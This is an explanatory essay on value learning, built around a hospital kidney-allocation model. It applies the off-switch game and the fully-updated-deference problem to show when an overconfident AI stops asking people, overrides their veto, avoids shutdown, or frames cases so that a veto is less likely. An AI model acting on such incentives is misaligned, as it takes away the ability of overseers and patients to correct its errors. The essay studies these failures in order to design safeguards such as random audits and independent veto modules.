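Even a precise estimate would measure only how often unseen values come up, and a value that rarely comes up can matter more than all the others. Suppose one missing value affects every decision and causes regret of 0.1 each time, while another affects one decision in 1,000 and causes regret of 500. The second causes five times as much regret on average. Consent is a plausible example of a rarely mentioned value that matters a lot. Hardly anyone asked to choose between two patients would mention that both should have agreed to the operation, because people take consent for granted.

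The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the statements. "She has waited six years" and "he was next in line" could both go under fairness, or under two separate headings. With ten broad headings, none of the 500 statements might be alone under its heading, which gives an estimate of 0%. With 120 narrow headings, 30 of the same statements might be alone, which gives 6%. The headings should be as fine as the distinctions the system will have to make, and a second person should sort the statements independently to check whether they get a similar estimate.

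Above all, the calculation assumes that future statements will come from the same kinds of people about the same kinds of situation. People seldom mention values that are not yet under threat, as the recommender example suggests. A team can reveal some threats earlier by having people judge a simulated trial system that optimizes for the current value model as strongly as possible. After ten simulated years of kidney allocation, the judges would see patients who had waited the whole time, and someone would probably object even if the original survey had never mentioned waiting.

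Simulation can't supply situations that its designers haven't imagined. For example, surgeons have begun to transplant kidneys from genetically modified pigs into people, but nobody who was asked to choose between two patients for a human kidney had any reason to mention a pig's welfare.

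## What should happen after collection stops?

After a hospital finishes its survey, it still needs someone who can notice when the value model gets a decision wrong and stop the system. An AI system can be less likely to let people intervene when it is more certain about what they value. Stopping data collection too early can therefore leave errors in the model and remove the system's reason to let anyone correct them.

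### Why a confident system stops asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's only goal is to maximise value for the person, but it doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

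Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. If the robot waits, a person who knows which case it is will veto the bad action, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

Now suppose more data lower the robot's estimated probability of the bad case to 1%. Acting is then worth 9.5 and waiting 9.9, so the veto adds only 0.4. If asking takes 0.5 worth of the person's time, the robot does better by acting without asking. It stops asking once its estimate falls below 1.25%.

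Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly and asking carries no penalty, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The veto is valuable because it carries information about whether the action is good. If a coin toss decided whether the robot could go ahead, waiting would be worth only 2.5 in the first example, half as much as acting at once.

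People also make mistakes, which can give the robot a reason to avoid the veto even when there is no penalty for asking. Suppose the person gives the wrong verdict one time in 20. When the bad case has a probability of 0.1, waiting is worth 8.35 and acting is worth only 5. When that probability is 0.01, waiting is worth 9.39 and acting is worth 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

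That balance fails if the robot is overconfident. Suppose the bad case actually has a 10% probability, but the robot estimates 1% because its value model leaves something out. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the robot values acting at 9.5 and asking at 9.4, so it acts. On average it achieves 5, when asking would have achieved 8.5, a loss of 3.5 per decision that the robot can't detect from its own calculations.

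### A system that has learned all it can

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, calls a more general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which wants AI systems to pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those are. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about that, but not about whether to make paperclips.

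A system that is unsure what people want can let them decide, but it can also study them until it knows. In the first example above, a robot that could find out which case it faced by watching people would achieve the full 9 without giving anyone a veto. Once a system has learned everything it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can act on what it learns later.

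This would be harmless if the system always ended up with the right values, but a system with the wrong values may override people's objections. Suppose a robot gives the bad case a 1% probability, and someone who is wrong one time in 20 vetoes its action. The veto raises that probability to only 16%, because a mistaken objection to a good action is still the more likely explanation. Going ahead is then worth about 2, so the robot would do better by overriding the veto than by stopping. If it had started from the correct 10%, the same veto would have raised the probability to 68%, and going ahead would have been worth about −24.

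Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a set-up in which a system assists a person whose values it has to infer. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed scenarios in which errors in such a system's reward function remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands. *Human Control* (2023), following Soares and colleagues, defines a system as corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. The paper adds that CIRL systems can be corrigible in some toy problems, but that an inaccurate prior undermines people's ability to correct important errors.

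A correction can also fail when the true goal is among the candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is best under two different goals. Seeing the person take that action can't make the system certain which goal they have, however reliably they act. Suppose the action is the only best one under the true goal but is tied for best with two others under the other goal. A system that initially gives the true goal a probability of 10% will raise it only to 25%.

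Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a system can have reason to defer to a person even if it knows that person's values exactly, because the person may know something about the world that the system doesn't, such as that a patient has just withdrawn consent. Another fair reply to MIRI is that a system with a fixed goal is no more likely to defer, and that uncertainty at least provides a period in which correction works. But neither reply helps much if the system mistakes an informed objection for a human error.

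*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) offers a partial remedy. It found that a robot obeys too rarely when its model lacks relevant features, and more often when its model has extra, irrelevant ones. Designers who want a robot to err towards obedience should therefore give it a richer model than they think it needs.

The paper also proposes a way to detect missing features from the first order a person gives. A robot that adopts whichever weights best explain the orders so far should nearly always obey the first one, because some set of weights will usually explain it. Suppose a doctor's first order is to give a kidney to the patient who would gain fewer years and has fewer dependents, but has waited longer. A model that allows only positive weights on years and dependents can't explain this order, so the robot should become more obedient. The paper still favours robots that eventually decide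 for themselves when to obey, since a robot with a perfect model can do better than a blindly obedient one.

Carey's approach requires less of the system to be correct. A shutdown command might take effect as long as one small, verified module works, even if the reward function is wrong. A hospital could have a separate program cancel any allocation that a doctor vetoes, regardless of how the value model scores it. Carey warns that simple ways to provide such a guarantee within value learning have problems. For instance, a system that plans ahead might learn to present cases in ways that make a veto less likely.

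### When a concept comes apart

A value model can also become wrong after collection stops because its concepts no longer fit the world. Armstrong calls this model splintering. Under new conditions, a concept that was precise enough for the training cases splits into several, and the training data don't show which of them people cared about.

Suppose the hospital's model gives waiting time a weight of 0.4 per year. When judges took the survey, every year on the waiting list was also a year without a working kidney. Then surgeons begin using pig kidneys to keep patients in fair health until a human kidney is available. Patient G has been on the list for six years but had a working pig kidney for four of them. Patient H, who is otherwise identical, has been on the list for four years without a working kidney. If the weight applies to time on the list, G scores 2.4 and H scores 1.6, and the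 model predicts that 69% of judges will choose G. If it applies to time without a working kidney, G scores 0.8 and H still scores 1.6, and the model predicts that 31% will choose G.

*Technical model refinement formalism* represents a model as a set of features, a set of environments that those features describe, and a probability distribution. Splintering occurs when one environment in the old model corresponds to several in a more detailed one. This can happen even if the world doesn't change. If the hospital starts recording the number of days each patient has spent on dialysis, it will also have to decide which measure the old weight applies to.

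The hospital can now ask specifically about patients like G and H. By Lee's formula, about 73 judgments on such patients would usually be enough to detect a preference as strong as 69%. Until it has them, the hospital could let the system decide only cases where both readings favour the same patient. Someone first has to notice that the readings can favour different patients, which is easiest when both quantities are on record and the correlation between them starts to fall.

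### Making the stop provisional

The simplest precaution is to use the system only in domains where it has passed its tests. The kidney model could decide between patients who would gain 5 to 15 years, the range its survey covered, and leave those who would gain more to a committee. This rule doesn't depend on how confident the model is. But the rule can detect only unfamiliar values of recorded features, so it would miss a change in waiting times if nobody recorded them.

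Within its permitted domain, a system can abstain by handing a case to a person when it is too unsure to decide. Under a rule from the off-switch game, the system asks when the expected loss that a veto would prevent exceeds the burden of asking. But the system calculates that loss with its own value model, which may be wrong.

The hospital can avoid this circularity by sending a random sample of decisions to a panel, however confident the system is. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, 30 random decisions have a 96% chance of including at least one error. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance is only 26%. The panel should see the full case files, because otherwise it can't object to something the model has left out.

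Asking the same questions in the same words at intervals can detect changes in people's values, but these changes have to be distinguished from the ordinary variation in their answers. Suppose 73% of judges preferred patient A in the original survey. With a new random sample each round, the hospital needs about 450 judges per round for a 90% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points, and about 1,740 for a change of 5. Each round also needs an open question about what the cases leave out, because the old questions don't cover new options such as pig kidney transplants.

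The hospital should also state in advance which results would reopen collection. It might collect new judgments if any of these things happens:

- The panel overturns at least three of the 30 decisions it reviews in a month.
- The answer to a repeated question shifts by more than 10 points.
- Several people independently object for a reason that the model has no feature for.
- Two features that went together in the survey stop doing so.
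- A new treatment or a new group of patients arrives.

A lower threshold misses fewer problems but causes more false alarms. Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 2% and the panel recognises every error. The rule of three would then cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 10%, the rule would have a 59% chance of catching the rise in any one month and an 83% chance of catching it within two. A rule of two would have an 82% chance of catching it in any one month, but would cause false alarms in 12% of months when the error rate was still 2%.

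### How OpenAI has revised its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI uses it to guide training and evaluation. Although it isn't a value model, its revisions show how a developer can keep updating its account of what people want. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version drew on feedback about the first version and on experience with real users.

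OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US. Each person saw 5 to 20 chatbot requests on contested subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read, and compared the two sets of rankings.

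People agreed with the reasoning model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the reasoning model had already learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI also acknowledges that another model might apply the Spec differently.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model wrote amendments and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. Only the researcher recognised that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase, a website that summarised the results, the proposals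 OpenAI did not adopt were for tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

The revisions that followed appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and, for the latest one, in a copy of OpenAI's announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*:

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Rules for agents that take actions in the world, a new order of authority among instructions, and some improvements based on public input |
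| October 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusions and mania, and a new section on isolation and emotional reliance on the model |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Guidance on false premises and on being clear about the model's capabilities and limits |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values, with guidance on judgment in unfamiliar situations and on human oversight |

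According to the release notes, the survey led only to "several other improvements" in the September revision, so its effect seems to have been modest. The larger changes that month came with the move from chatbots to agents.

The survey was also better suited to refining existing principles than to finding missing ones. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the survey's requests came from 12 principles in the February 2025 Spec, such as fairness, empathy and expressing uncertainty. None of the 12 was specifically about emotional reliance. OpenAI noted in August 2025 that participants had judged erotica without weighing emotional reliance. It added a section on emotional reliance two months later, but its notes don't attribute the addition to the survey.

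People's explanations were more open-ended than their rankings, because participants could write their own criteria for a good answer. After removing unusable criteria and adding their own, Hitzig and colleagues had about 15,000. They asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people to rank newly written answers to 140 of the requests. In both groups, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore apply to people who didn't help write them, but they leave much of an individual's choice unexplained. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four popular, compatible criteria per request. The full version is better for finding missing values, because the shorter one tends to drop unusual concerns.

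OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually prompts a revision: public feedback, problems that staff find during development, changes in company policy, and new capabilities or products. It doesn't give thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how much evidence would change a particular rule. OpenAI does want to avoid making the Spec an "unstable moving target".

Frequently revising the rules makes progress harder to measure. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios that cover as much of its Model Spec as possible, and newer models comply better. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules written after their release. Keeping an unchanged set of scenarios alongside the current one would separate changes in the models from changes in the rules.

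Under the October 2026 revision, models should use judgment in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human direction and oversight. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a model that followed this guidance would defer even when it was confident. But writing the guidance down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI says that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

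### Stopping too early or asking too long

We can compare the two mistakes using the figures from the off-switch game. If the bad case really has a probability of 1%, asking about every decision loses 0.5 and prevents an average loss of 0.4, for a net loss of 0.1 per decision. If the probability is really 10%, failing to ask loses 3.5 per decision. The system should therefore keep asking as long as there is more than about a 3% chance that its model puts the probability at 1% when it is really 10%. The model can't estimate that chance itself, so a team has to estimate it from evidence such as random reviews or the record of similar models.

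Delay also loses value if the system would improve on current practice. Suppose hospital staff achieve an average value of 4 per decision and the system would achieve 5 without supervision. Each decision made without the system then loses an average of 1, even though the system is far from perfect. The hospital would do better to introduce the system with a veto, if that could raise the average to 8.5, than to spend another year on the survey.

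But a veto is useful only while reviewers are attentive. After approving hundreds of good decisions, they may start to approve everything, and the hospital then loses 0.5 per decision to review while the system still achieves only 5. A panel that looks closely at 30 cases can therefore be more useful than a doctor who clicks "approve" on 1,000. The hospital can check the panel's attention by occasionally planting an obvious error in a case.

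How long to keep asking also depends on whether someone can undo a mistake. A chatbot developer can reasonably stop early and learn from complaints, because the next update can correct the chatbot's tone. Since a hospital can't reverse its decision after transplanting a kidney, it has good reason to keep a doctor's veto on allocations long after its model has stopped changing.
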